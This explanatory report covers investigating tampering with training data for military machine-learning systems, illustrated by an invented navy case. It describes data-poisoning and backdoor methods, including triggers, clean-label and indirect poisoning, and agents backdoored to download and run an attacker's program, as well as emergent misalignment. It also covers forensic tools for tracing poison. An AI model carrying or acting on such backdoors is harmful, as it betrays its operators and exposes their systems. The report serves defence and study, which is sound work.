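# Assessing tampering found in the development of a military machine-learning system when its effect is unknown

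## What does it mean to discover tampering whose effect is unknown?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect the examples, and a training program adjusts a long list of numbers until they turn the examples into the right answers. The resulting program, called a *model*, turns an input, such as an image or a text, into an output. The numbers inside it, called *weights*, determine its behaviour. Militaries want models for tasks ranging from finding ships in imagery to spotting intruders on a network.

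A model learns its behaviour from data, so someone who can change the data can change the behaviour. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, is based on this point. *Tampering* is any unauthorised change to training data, training code or weights. *Compromise* is a broader term for the state of a system whose development an intruder or insider could alter, whether or not its behaviour changed. For example, a system is compromised if an intruder had unrestricted access to its training servers for a month, even if they changed nothing.

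Sometimes an organisation finds tampering and cannot quickly tell whether the model now behaves differently. Working out what a compromise changed in the system's behaviour is called an *impact assessment*, and it can take longer than the organisation has. In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Wyatt Hoffman warned that a state detecting a compromised training process in a crisis might have no quick way to tell whether its attacker can now defeat the system. A 2023 CSET policy brief on AI in military decision-making added that such a discovery could push leaders towards deliberate escalation if war already looked imminent.

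### How engineers build a model, and where someone could alter it

Engineers building a model that recognises ships in photographs go through roughly five steps: they collect and label data, train the model, fine-tune it, test it and deploy it. In practice, teams revisit, interleave and skip steps, so *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a framework for forensic investigators, deliberately leaves its seven stages unordered. An investigator who trusted a fixed order might ignore a later stage because the crime happened in an earlier one.

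To collect data, the engineers take pictures from their own sensors, buy datasets from data brokers or download them from the web. People then label each picture, for example as a frigate, tanker or fishing boat. Labelling is slow and hard to automate, so organisations often assign it to crowds or scattered teams, some of them at outside firms. Each labeller has an account, and whoever controls an account may be able to change a picture or its label. A supplier can alter a dataset before delivery. An outsider can plant material at the source. Some large public image collections point to pictures on web domains that their owners have let lapse, and NSA and its partners estimate that gaining enough control to corrupt such a collection would cost roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some. *Data poisoning* is tampering with training data to change what the model learns.

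During training, the program runs the labelled pictures through the model in batches, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. As training proceeds, the engineers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, an attacker at this stage might control part of the data, its labels, the weights, or the code, including the random number generator or a third-party library.

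Many teams take an existing model, often someone else's, and train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which is called *fine-tuning*. A ship-recognition team might fine-tune a general image model on naval photographs, and the resulting model inherits whatever the general model learned. That can include a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels that makes a model return the answer the attacker chose. This is why Hoffman sees contractors and open-source projects as ways in for intruders. A flaw planted there can travel into a training environment with much tighter controls.

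Testing means running the model on pictures the engineers kept out of training and counting the right answers. Changing the test pictures doesn't alter the model's weights, but it can hide tampering elsewhere. If the same labeller marked frigates as tankers in both the training and test pictures, the test counts the model's answer as correct when it repeats the mistake.

Then the engineers deploy the model. They compress it, build it into a larger program and install it on a ship or at a headquarters. Sometimes they rewrite parts of the system in another programming language, which Staeves and colleagues note can introduce errors or even a backdoor. Someone with access to the installation process could also replace the whole model.

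### An invented case

The case that follows is invented. No real navy, contractor or incident stands behind it.

A navy's engineers trained a ship-recognition model on 200,000 labelled images. They now discover that someone used a contractor's account to alter 2,000 of the images. A commander needs the system in 72 hours.

The engineers know little else. They do not know whether the contractor or someone else with the contractor's password made the changes, or whether that person meant any harm. They have found 2,000 changes so far, and there may be more.

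The navy also does not yet know what to call the incident. It is certainly a compromise and involves tampering. Whether it is data poisoning depends on whether the person responsible meant to affect the model, and a careless contractor who bulk-edited files without permission would have had no such aim. Vassilev and colleagues use a looser definition, in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Whether the model has a backdoor depends on what it learned, which nobody has examined yet.

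Even if the culprit was hostile, the facts fit more than one plan. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes sabotage, which degrades what a model can do, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. A saboteur would want the navy's model to miss more ships of every kind, while an attacker attempting subversion would want it to work well except when one particular ship was in view.

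The engineers can investigate the model in several ways during those 72 hours. They may have a *provenance record*, a log of where the data came from, who changed it and when. They may also have, or have time to train, a *reference model*, which is a model trained without the suspect data, to compare with the suspect one. They can run tests for tampering, and the important figure for any such test is its *detection rate*, the share of tampered models that it correctly flags. If none of this clears the model in time, the commander can turn to a *fallback*, the older system or human procedure that takes over when the navy withdraws the model. The quality of the fallback matters a great deal, especially when another state's ships are nearby, because doubt about one's own equipment can weaken *crisis stability*, the degree to which a confrontation between states is free of pressure to strike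 first.

### Three questions that people run together

When the engineers report their findings, the commander will probably ask whether the system is broken. That combines three questions. Did someone alter something? Did the alteration change the model's behaviour? Does the change matter for the mission?

Finding out whether someone altered something takes fairly ordinary checks of files and accounts. An engineer can compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, when the file arrives and again before training. If the codes differ, the file has changed. The NSA and its partners recommend hashes, digital signatures on every revision and a log that nobody can rewrite. The search is harder if a team kept none of these, but Staeves and colleagues still class it as work for existing forensic methods, which need adapting because training sets are too large for anyone to inspect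 by hand and automated searches for anomalies remain too unreliable. In the invented case, the engineers already know that someone altered something.

Confirming that the data was tampered with does not settle how the model will behave, because the tampering could have had no effect or created an almost perfectly reliable backdoor. If the contractor's account was used only to crop 2,000 pictures slightly, and the labels stayed correct, the model would very likely perform as it would have anyway. If somebody chose the 2,000 changes with care, the effect could be large. Hoffman describes an experiment on a model that sorts computer files into malicious and harmless. Researchers tampered with 1% of the training data, and the model then classified malicious files carrying a chosen mark as harmless 97% of the time. That figure is not a forecast for the navy's model, which handles photographs,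 and the researchers designed their changes to work. But the experiment shows that tampering with only 1% of the training data can be enough to create a reliable backdoor.

Staeves and colleagues make the same distinction when they sort the questions an investigator may face by whether current techniques can answer them. They judge that existing methods, with some adaptation, can answer most questions about changes to data. They know of no forensic method that predicts how data will affect the resulting model, and they place that question among those that need entirely new techniques.

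Good scores on the usual tests do not show what the tampering did either. As a rule of thumb for models in service, NSA and its partners say that a slow decline in performance suggests the world has drifted away from the training data, while an abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attacker. This rule is reasonable for detecting sabotage but protects poorly against a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a backdoor attacker needs a trigger that is rare in normal use, so that the model's everyday performance stays good and nobody grows suspicious.

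Strange behaviour does not prove that the tampering caused it. Hoffman recounts how researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that certain strings of characters made a commercial antivirus model from Cylance treat almost any file as safe. With those strings attached, 84% of a sample of 384 malicious files got through. Nobody had sabotaged the product; the flaw arose in training. (Cylance disputed how the researchers described the flaw and said that it had fixed it.) The navy's engineers might well find that their model confuses two classes of tanker, but it might have done so anyway. They need to know how the model differs from the one they would have had without the altered images, which is why a reference model is so useful.

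The mission question depends on facts outside the model. The alteration may have taught the model to misread a type of fishing boat that never sails in the commander's waters, in which case its behaviour has changed but the change hardly matters for this operation. Or the model may miss only one additional ship in a thousand, which matters a great deal if that ship is the submarine tender the commander is looking for. The answer also depends on how the output is used. If an analyst checks every detection against radar, the analyst loses a few minutes to a wrong label. If officers look only at the contacts that the model flags, they will not see a ship it misses. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any acceptable level of risk for machine-learning systems because it depends so heavily on the use, and the same is true for a suspect model three days before an operation.

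The commander can therefore start on the mission question without waiting for the engineers. She can ask how much harm the model would do if it behaved in the worst plausible way. If it would do very little because people check everything anyway, the technical inquiry does not need to be rushed. If she could lose the ship, confirmed tampering is a serious concern even while nobody knows whether the model changed. She cannot tell which situation she is in from the fact of tampering alone.

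### Why altered software is easier

This may seem odd to anyone who has dealt with a hacked computer program. When someone slips malicious code into a program, engineers can compare the altered version with a clean one, isolate the part that differs, read what it does and remove it. The work can be hard, since attackers disguise their code and some malware rewrites parts of itself as it spreads. But finding the malicious code gives engineers a good start on working out its effect, and once they understand the code, they usually know how it changed the program's behaviour.

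Training turned the altered photographs into tiny shifts across a great many weights, and later batches of pictures shifted those same weights again. Deleting the 2,000 images from the dataset today would leave the weights unchanged. Nor can the engineers open the model and read what it learned from the images, because the weights are numbers that no person chose. Hoffman points out that developers cannot simply patch a model as they would a program. They have to retrain it, and a model hardened against one deception may become easier to fool with another. He was writing about attackers who feed crafted inputs to a finished model, but the obstacle seems much the same after tampering, because nobody can point to the part that needs fixing.

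Cryptographers can often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. They add that engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work.

Some tampering with a machine-learning system is much like ordinary software tampering. If an intruder swapped the navy's model for another during installation, engineers could compare the installed file with the original, see that they differ, and put the original back. Staeves and colleagues list this among the questions that established techniques can already answer. A change to the training code is an intermediate case, because engineers can find and read the altered line but may still be unable to say what it did to the weights over a long training run. When sorting real incidents, it matters most whether the alteration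 came before or after training. The contractor's account altered the 2,000 images before training, so the engineers can open every image and see exactly what changed, but still not know what the model learned.

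## Why is the effect of altered training data hard to predict?

Opening the 2,000 altered images doesn't tell the navy's engineers what their model learned, because no image has an effect of its own. Training looks for the weights that give the lowest average error over the whole dataset. With θ standing for all the weights together, it tries to make this number as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)]

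Here n is the number of examples (200,000 for the navy), and ℓᵢ(θ) is the *loss* on example i, which grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. Language models also train on an average loss. Their label is the next word of the text, and the loss is high when the model gives that word a low probability.

Training reduces the average error across all examples, so a change to the weights that does worse on one photograph but slightly better on a thousand others counts as an improvement. How an altered image changes the weights also depends on their values at that point, which depend on every earlier batch. If a thousand untouched images have the same effect on the weights as an altered one, deleting the altered one changes almost nothing. Methods for tracing an output back to particular training examples give only estimates.

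The formula does help with a rougher question, which is when altered images are likely to matter at all. With 1% of the images altered, the average becomes:

L(θ) = 0.99 × (average loss on untouched images) + 0.01 × (average loss on altered images)

The model can afford to learn what the altered images teach if doing so costs it little on the untouched ones. Suppose the dataset has 40,000 frigates and the intruder relabelled 2,000 of them, picked at random, as tankers. Nothing in the pictures separates the relabelled frigates from the rest, so the best the model can do on average is to call every frigate a frigate with about 95% confidence. Its answers barely change. (A large model might instead memorise the odd pictures one by one, which would also do little to its answers on new ones.)

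If all 2,000 relabelled frigates share some feature that no other image has, the model can lower both parts of the sum at once by answering "tanker" when it sees the feature and "frigate" otherwise. A model that does this has a backdoor, even though the number of altered images and their false labels are the same as before. The engineers will probably spot the feature if it is a painted white square, but they may not if it is a certain quality of evening light.

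The loss is also averaged only over the images in the dataset. Many different settings of the weights can reach nearly the same low loss but produce different outputs for images outside it, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one setting over another.

### Which kinds of poisoning an accuracy score would catch

The crudest poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Hoffman notes that such an attack, even an unsophisticated one, could reduce performance dramatically. Ordinary accuracy scores will usually reveal it if the test pictures are clean and the damage exceeds the normal variation between training runs. The size of the damage is still hard to predict. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments that mixed gibberish, or answers that switched into French, into the training text of language models and then scored the models on clean text. The harm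 from a given dose of poison varied with the size of the model and how far training had progressed.

A second sort of poisoning changes a model's answers only on chosen inputs. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short statements that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and shifted the trained models' preference between the two. An accuracy score reveals this only if the test contains enough of the affected inputs. Suppose the navy tests a model on 10,000 pictures, 20 of which show one class of submarine tender, and the model now gets all 20 wrong. Its accuracy drops by at most 0.2 percentage points, which could pass for noise. Separate scores for each class of ship would show the problem, but only if someone had listed that tender as a class.

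Accuracy scores are least useful for detecting backdoors, because the test pictures would have to contain the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that type commands into a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the text that the underlying language models first learned from, so that a trigger would make the agent download and run an attacker's program. After that first stage of training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On a later test of command-line skill, the poisoned agents got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean one. On ordinary requests from that test, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues conclude that testing an agent's abilities on clean inputs does not reveal the backdoor.

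### How much altered data it takes

For years researchers assumed that an attacker had to control some fixed share of the training data. The malware experiment that Hoffman cites, in which 1% of the data was tampered with, reflects this assumption. Later studies of language models commonly used 0.1%. The assumption was reassuring for anyone with a very large dataset, because an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount of text to reach even 0.1%.

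In October 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). To test whether larger models take more documents to poison, they trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to write normally otherwise. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

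Each model's score was how much the phrase raised the *perplexity* of its writing. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is, and a rise of 50 means visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, models of every size ended training with a rise above 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text, or about 420,000 tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the same dataset would have taken 260 million tokens.

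The split average above suggests why the share of poisoned text matters so little. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not directly teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text, and that this number need not grow with the dataset. In Anthropic's published results, the two largest models behaved normally after the trigger phrase until they had seen somewhere over 100 poisoned documents, and then the gibberish rose steeply. Halving the number of altered examples will therefore not necessarily halve the effect.

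The pattern held in fine-tuning, which is closer to the navy's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and a fairly harmless one, and a model with 13 billion weights is small beside the largest current ones. Anthropic also says earlier work found it harder to backdoor code or bypass a model's safety rules than to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not check whether backdoors planted during the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers normally add.

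One result suggests that harder behaviour needs more planted data. Hu and colleagues tried their command-running backdoor with only 2,500 planted documents, ten times as many as Souly used, though much shorter. It fired on 1.4% of the test requests, even though they counted a request as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

The navy cannot conclude anything by comparing its 2,000 images with the figure of 250, because the numbers come from different kinds of model learning different things. The study does show that a small percentage of altered data is no reason for reassurance, so an officer who hears that 99% of the data is untouched has learned very little about the model.

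### Poisoned examples that never show the behaviour

In the cases so far, an investigator who read every altered example would at least have seen the planted behaviour, such as the phrase followed by gibberish or the frigate labelled as a tanker. With *indirect poisoning*, even reading every altered example would not reveal it.

Each training example shifts the model's weights in some direction. Two examples that look nothing alike can shift them in nearly the same direction, and the resulting weights depend only on the shift. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used this to teach a language model a secret response to a secret prompt without including the pair in the training text. They computed the shift that the pair would have caused, then searched for other text that would cause as similar a shift as possible.

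The researchers tested this on models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The largest model's answers matched the secret so closely that the odds of a clean model doing so by chance were about 1 in 10⁵⁵. Scores on seven common benchmarks did not differ significantly from those of clean models. The researchers had a benign purpose, which was to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. They adapted the idea from work on images in which a model learned a false label for a picture that was never in its training set, a result that should matter to a navy that uses a ship classifier.

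The text version of the attack is weak for now. Bouaziz and colleagues assumed they knew the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. The planted text is incoherent, and an off-the-shelf filter marked all of it as low quality. The researchers also did not test whether the secret survives fine-tuning.

Still, the result limits what can be concluded from inspecting altered data and finding nothing wrong. If the navy's engineers find no mislabelled ships or odd marks in the 2,000 images, they have ruled out the obvious kinds of attack, but they haven't shown that the tampering had no effect on the model.

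### Narrow data with broad effects

Two findings from 2025 suggest that, at least in language models, altered training data can cause damage outside the subject that was altered. Investigators who find altered pictures of tankers would naturally test the system on tankers, but those tests alone may miss other damage.

One reason is *emergent misalignment*. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure computer code. The model then began to give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Later researchers got similar results by fine-tuning on risky financial advice and on car maintenance advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a preregistered survey.

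The same paper offers an explanation. A model can reduce its loss on the insecure code either by learning only to write insecure code or by becoming generally harmful. Becoming generally harmful was the more stable and efficient solution, so training tends to produce it. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying how the size of the training steps changed over a run, but they found no schedule under which the model learned the narrow task as well with meaningfully less damage elsewhere.

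The damage was also uneven. Average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others, with higher scores safer. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions from how the model represented each question before the fine-tuning. At least half of the variation remained unexplained, even though the researchers knew exactly what they had put into the data.

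Researchers fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, as one might expect, but the most upvoted answers also caused some, though less. So odd new behaviour after fine-tuning doesn't prove that anyone meant harm.

In the other finding, *subliminal learning*, Cloud and colleagues told one model to love cats and had it write out sequences of numbers. They threw away any output that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model started naming cats as its favourite animal, which a reader of the dataset could not have predicted.

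*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning happens only under narrow conditions. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. With a medium-sized add-on and the same standing instruction in training and testing, one student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, against 8.9% before the fine-tuning. Removing the instruction at test time lowered the rate to 12.9%. With the smallest add-on in the same comparison, the rate was 1.0%, lower than before the fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of an add-on, the effect disappeared.

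Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artefact, which is reassuring for anyone worried about spies hiding messages in number lists, but less so for anyone assessing impact. Many teams use LoRA, and an effect that depends on the size of the add-on and the wording of a standing instruction is easy to miss when tests use slightly different conditions. It is also unclear how widely the explanation applies, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models through the company's own fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service works.

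Both results should be applied to the navy's case with care. The emergent misalignment experiments used datasets made up of the harmful material, whereas only 1% of the navy's images were altered. The experiments all used language models, which have many more unrelated behaviours to disturb than a classifier that can only name types of ship. But a headquarters that fine-tunes a language model on maintenance reports, and then finds that someone altered them, should also check how the model behaves on other subjects.

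### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them only as much as is needed to fit the new examples. If those examples never contain the trigger, the model's response to the trigger has no effect on the new loss, so nothing in the new data corrects it directly. This is how tampering in a base model carries over to the fine-tuned model. Hoffman pointed out that this makes a shared base model an attractive target, because a single backdoor could reach many commercial and military systems.

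Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor all the way down the line. After poisoning the first stage of training, they put each model through three further stages on clean data to turn it into a working agent. They used two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in an ordinary request. The share of requests on which the finished agents ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts varied enormously:

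| Weights in the model | Trigger: file path with the company's name | Trigger: rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The share of poisoned text was 0.1% in every cell. The form of the planted documents also mattered. These figures come from documents that stated the association as a fact in ordinary prose. When the documents imitated conversations instead, the figures fell from 92.7% to 3.2% and from 10.5% to zero. Results also varied by chance. The 10.5% is an average over three training runs that differed only in their random starting points, and one of those runs reached 20.0%. An investigator who knew the share of poisoned text, the documents and the model's size could still have made a prediction that was wrong by about a factor of two.

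The triggers also generalised differently. The agents responded to file paths they had never seen in training about as often as to those in the planted documents, so they had learned the general pattern. The language-switching backdoors in the study by Souly and colleagues were much more exact, and a similar-looking phrase did not set them off. An engineer who finds the trigger in the altered data can't tell from it how wide a range of inputs will activate the backdoor.

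Perhaps the most awkward result is that clean fine-tuning made the backdoor work. Straight after the poisoned first stage, the models rarely ran the attacker's command because they had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The first stage of clean fine-tuning taught them that format. A team could have tested the base model correctly for this behaviour, found almost nothing, and wrongly concluded that it was safe to build on.

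### Poisoning that fails or fades

Much tampering leaves no working backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to create one at any model size they tested. Hu and colleagues' imitation conversations had no effect when the trigger was the string of rare characters.

Much planted data also never reaches the training run. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text posted by an attacker in public comment sections would end up in a large web dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in their sample. Of simulated planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of web pages into plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would reach the dataset from about 0.13% of pages. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try between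 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. None of the text planted through online advertisements reached the dataset.

Even when poisoning works, its effect can fade with further training. Souly and colleagues took three models whose language-switching backdoors worked nearly every time and kept training them on clean text. All three backdoors weakened, but at different rates, and one that weakened quickly at first was later stronger than one of the others. The researchers declined to say what controlled the rate. The weakening also shows a limit of the argument from the training objective. Clean text puts no direct pressure on a model's response to the trigger, but training on it changes weights that the backdoor shares with the model's other behavior, and sometimes that is enough to disrupt the backdoor.

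The planted preference faded more when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean conversations. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the preference, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept under 15%. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that backdoors grew stronger with model size. A preference for one aircraft maker affects ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, which may protect it during clean fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues also measured success by checking which company a model rated as more likely, while Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 chances to misbehave. None of these experiments shows which difference matters, so nobody can yet predict from a model's size whether the effect of poisoned data will fade or persist.

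This is less reassuring for the navy than for a developer who trains on the open web. The contractor's account worked inside the labelling system, past any filters that screen outside material. If the altered images went in at the last stage of training, the model has had no later training on clean data that could have weakened the effect.

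## What can the records of the tampering tell investigators?

Whoever used the contractor's account left traces in ordinary computer records, such as logins, file histories and backups. Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with records of this kind. Examiners already know how to read them, and the records often help to date events elsewhere in the development. In many cases Staeves and colleagues would leave the model itself until last, because nobody has a reliable method for analysing it.

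### Working through the records in order

The investigators start by establishing the period in which someone could have tampered with the data. They need the login records of the contractor's account, the access log of the server that stores the images, and the dates of the backups. The start of the period matters most, because anything saved before then is probably clean. It should be the earliest moment the intruder could have had access, not the date of the oldest altered image, since there may be older changes that nobody has found. If the labelling tool kept no log, the operating system may still hold traces of which programs ran and which files changed. The contractor may hold some of the logs, in which case the navy may have to go through another country's courts to get them. If there are no logs at all, the period starts at the last backup the engineers trust.

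Next they list every record that changed. If the provenance record is complete, they can search it by account and date. But the labelling tool logs only changes made through it, so someone with direct access to the storage server could change files without leaving an entry. To find such changes, the engineers can hash every image and label and compare the hashes with those of a backup from before the window. The comparison also shows which images were added or deleted. With neither a log nor a backup, they would have to search 200,000 images for ones that look odd.

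The list shows which images changed, but the engineers need the originals to see how they changed. The sensor operators, the data broker and the labelling firm may each have kept the raw pictures, and the navy may have saved half-processed versions. The navy's software will have cropped and resized every picture before training, so the engineers have to put the originals through the same steps before comparing them. If the originals are gone, people can look at the pictures again and correct false labels, but they probably won't spot a faint pattern in the pixels without an original for comparison.

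Then the engineers find every model that learned from the altered images. They need a record of which version of the dataset each training run used. They also have to trace each affected model's checkpoints, any models that another team fine-tuned from it, and compressed versions already aboard ships. Teams sometimes use one model to label data for another, so false labels could have spread that way too. The engineers can rule out a model if its training run read its data before the window opened, because the altered images cannot have affected the result. Without training records, they have to suspect every model finished after the window opened, although invoices for rented hardware can help to date a run.

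Last, investigators try to infer what the intruder wanted. They sort the changes by whether the label, the picture or both were altered, and by class of ship, place and date. If two thousand labels are false, a random scatter suggests carelessness or crude sabotage, while a feature shared by the mislabelled pictures suggests a backdoor.

The attacker's aim is harder to infer if every label is correct. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes *clean-label* attacks, in which the attacker alters only the pictures. In one of these, Witches' Brew, faint changes to training images of one class make the finished model assign a particular, unaltered picture to that class. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that the pattern in the training images differs from the one at test time. If the navy found faint changes to 2,000 pictures of tankers, it could guess that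 somebody wanted another ship to pass as a tanker, but it could not tell from the pictures which ship. An intruder might also make many conspicuous changes to draw attention away from a few important ones.

### How data attribution works

The records show what went into the model. *Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The most direct method is to train the model again without one example and see whether the output changes, but nobody can do that 200,000 times. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining:

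influence(z_tr, z_te) = −∇ℓ(z_te, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_tr, θ\*)

- θ\* stands for the weights at the end of training.
- z_tr is a training example, meaning a picture with its label.
- z_te is the output under investigation, meaning a picture with the answer that the model gave.
- ℓ(z, θ\*) is the loss on z with those weights.
- ∇ℓ is the *gradient* of the loss, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.
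- ᵀ turns the list on its side, so that multiplying it by another list gives a single number.
- H is the *Hessian*, a table with a row and a column for every weight. It describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient on the training example gives the direction in which that example pushes the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ estimates how far the weights would move, given that the other examples resist the change. Multiplying by the gradient on the output converts that movement into a change in loss. A negative result means that giving the training example slightly more weight would lower the loss on the model's answer, so the example supports that answer. Multiplying the result by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, estimates how deleting the example would change the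 loss.

The formula gives only an approximation for a large neural network. It assumes that training ended at the exact minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function and that deleting the images would move the weights only slightly. Training usually stops somewhere else, and deleting 2,000 images together could move the weights much further. The formula also doesn't account for the order of the images in training.

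Shan and colleagues used an influence function to trace a simple backdoor in a small image classifier. The function's *precision* (the share of flagged images that were poisoned) and *recall* (the share of poisoned images that it flagged) were both below 69%. They think one reason is that poisoned images take effect as a group, and each contributes too little to measure.

The Hessian, H, accounts for most of the computing. For a model with 10 million weights, H has 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Shan and colleagues' computation for a model trained on 1.3 million pictures timed out after 15 days on four graphics processors.

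Engineers have since found approximations of H that take less computation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied one called EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion weights. It was about as accurate as older estimators, and the step involving H⁻¹ ran orders of magnitude faster. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports a test on a language model in which EK-FAC needed about 1.2 hours of preparation and then 3.6 seconds to score 500 training examples against one output. At that rate, scoring 200,000 examples would take about 24 minutes. The navy's classifier would run at a different speed, but the computation would probably fit into 72 hours, and accuracy is a bigger problem.

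### Methods that trace a bad output to its source

Because poisoned images act together, Shan and colleagues built a tool that searches for groups of them. It needs the model, the whole training set and one input that the model got wrong because of the attack. The tool sorts the training images into two clusters according to how each image affects the weights in the model's final layer. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one cluster, so that the copy gives every answer equal probability on those images. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, the tool discards that cluster as not responsible. It repeats this process on the remaining images until it cannot divide them any further.

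Shan and colleagues ran the tool 1,000 times on each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. Average precision was at least 98.4% and average recall at least 96.8%. A run took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. They also tested attacks designed to evade the tool, and these lowered precision and recall by only a few percentage points.

Two years later, Li and colleagues returned to influence functions. They tested three attacks on two datasets of small images, with 125 to 500 poisoned images in each training set of 50,000. When EK-FAC was used in the ordinary way, at most 3.2% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Their own method, Δ-Influence, measures how the influence scores change when one image that the poisoned model got wrong is altered. It gives the image a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and recalculates the scores, repeating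 this several times with different changes. The scores of poisoned images shift sharply in the same direction nearly every time, while those of clean images show no steady trend.

Δ-Influence found at least 96.9% of the poisoned images in four of the six combinations. Against Witches' Brew it found 62.4% on one collection and 19.4% on the other. After Li and colleagues retrained the models without the flagged images, every attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. But only 2.1% to 37.3% of the flagged images were poisoned, depending on the combination. That is acceptable for cleaning a dataset, since a large dataset can usually spare some clean images, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a labeller.

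Removing that 19.4% of the poisoned images stopped the attack completely, but the attack still worked every time when only the rest were removed. A small part of the 2,000 altered images could therefore be responsible for the entire effect, and the engineers might not be able to tell which part by looking.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, July 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method for investigating backdoors in tools that suggest the next lines of code to a programmer. Such a backdoor can make the tool suggest insecure code. CodeTracer starts from a bad suggestion that a user has reported, and does not use the model that produced it. A separate language model summarises what makes the suggestion unsafe. A search program then picks out the 500 fine-tuning examples that most resemble the unsafe code, and the language model judges whether each one has the same flaw.

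Gao and colleagues hid 20 poisoned examples (140 for one attack) among 80,000 clean files. Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, their method, CodeTracer, missed at most 3% of the poisoned examples. It took less than a minute and cost $0.33 per reported suggestion. Poison Forensics, which they ran for comparison, missed between 17% and 89%. CodeTracer's reported false-positive rate was close to zero, but the rate makes it look more precise than it was, because there were so many clean files. In one combination of attack and flaw, it flagged 40 clean files along with about 20 poisoned ones, so roughly two thirds of the files it flagged were clean.

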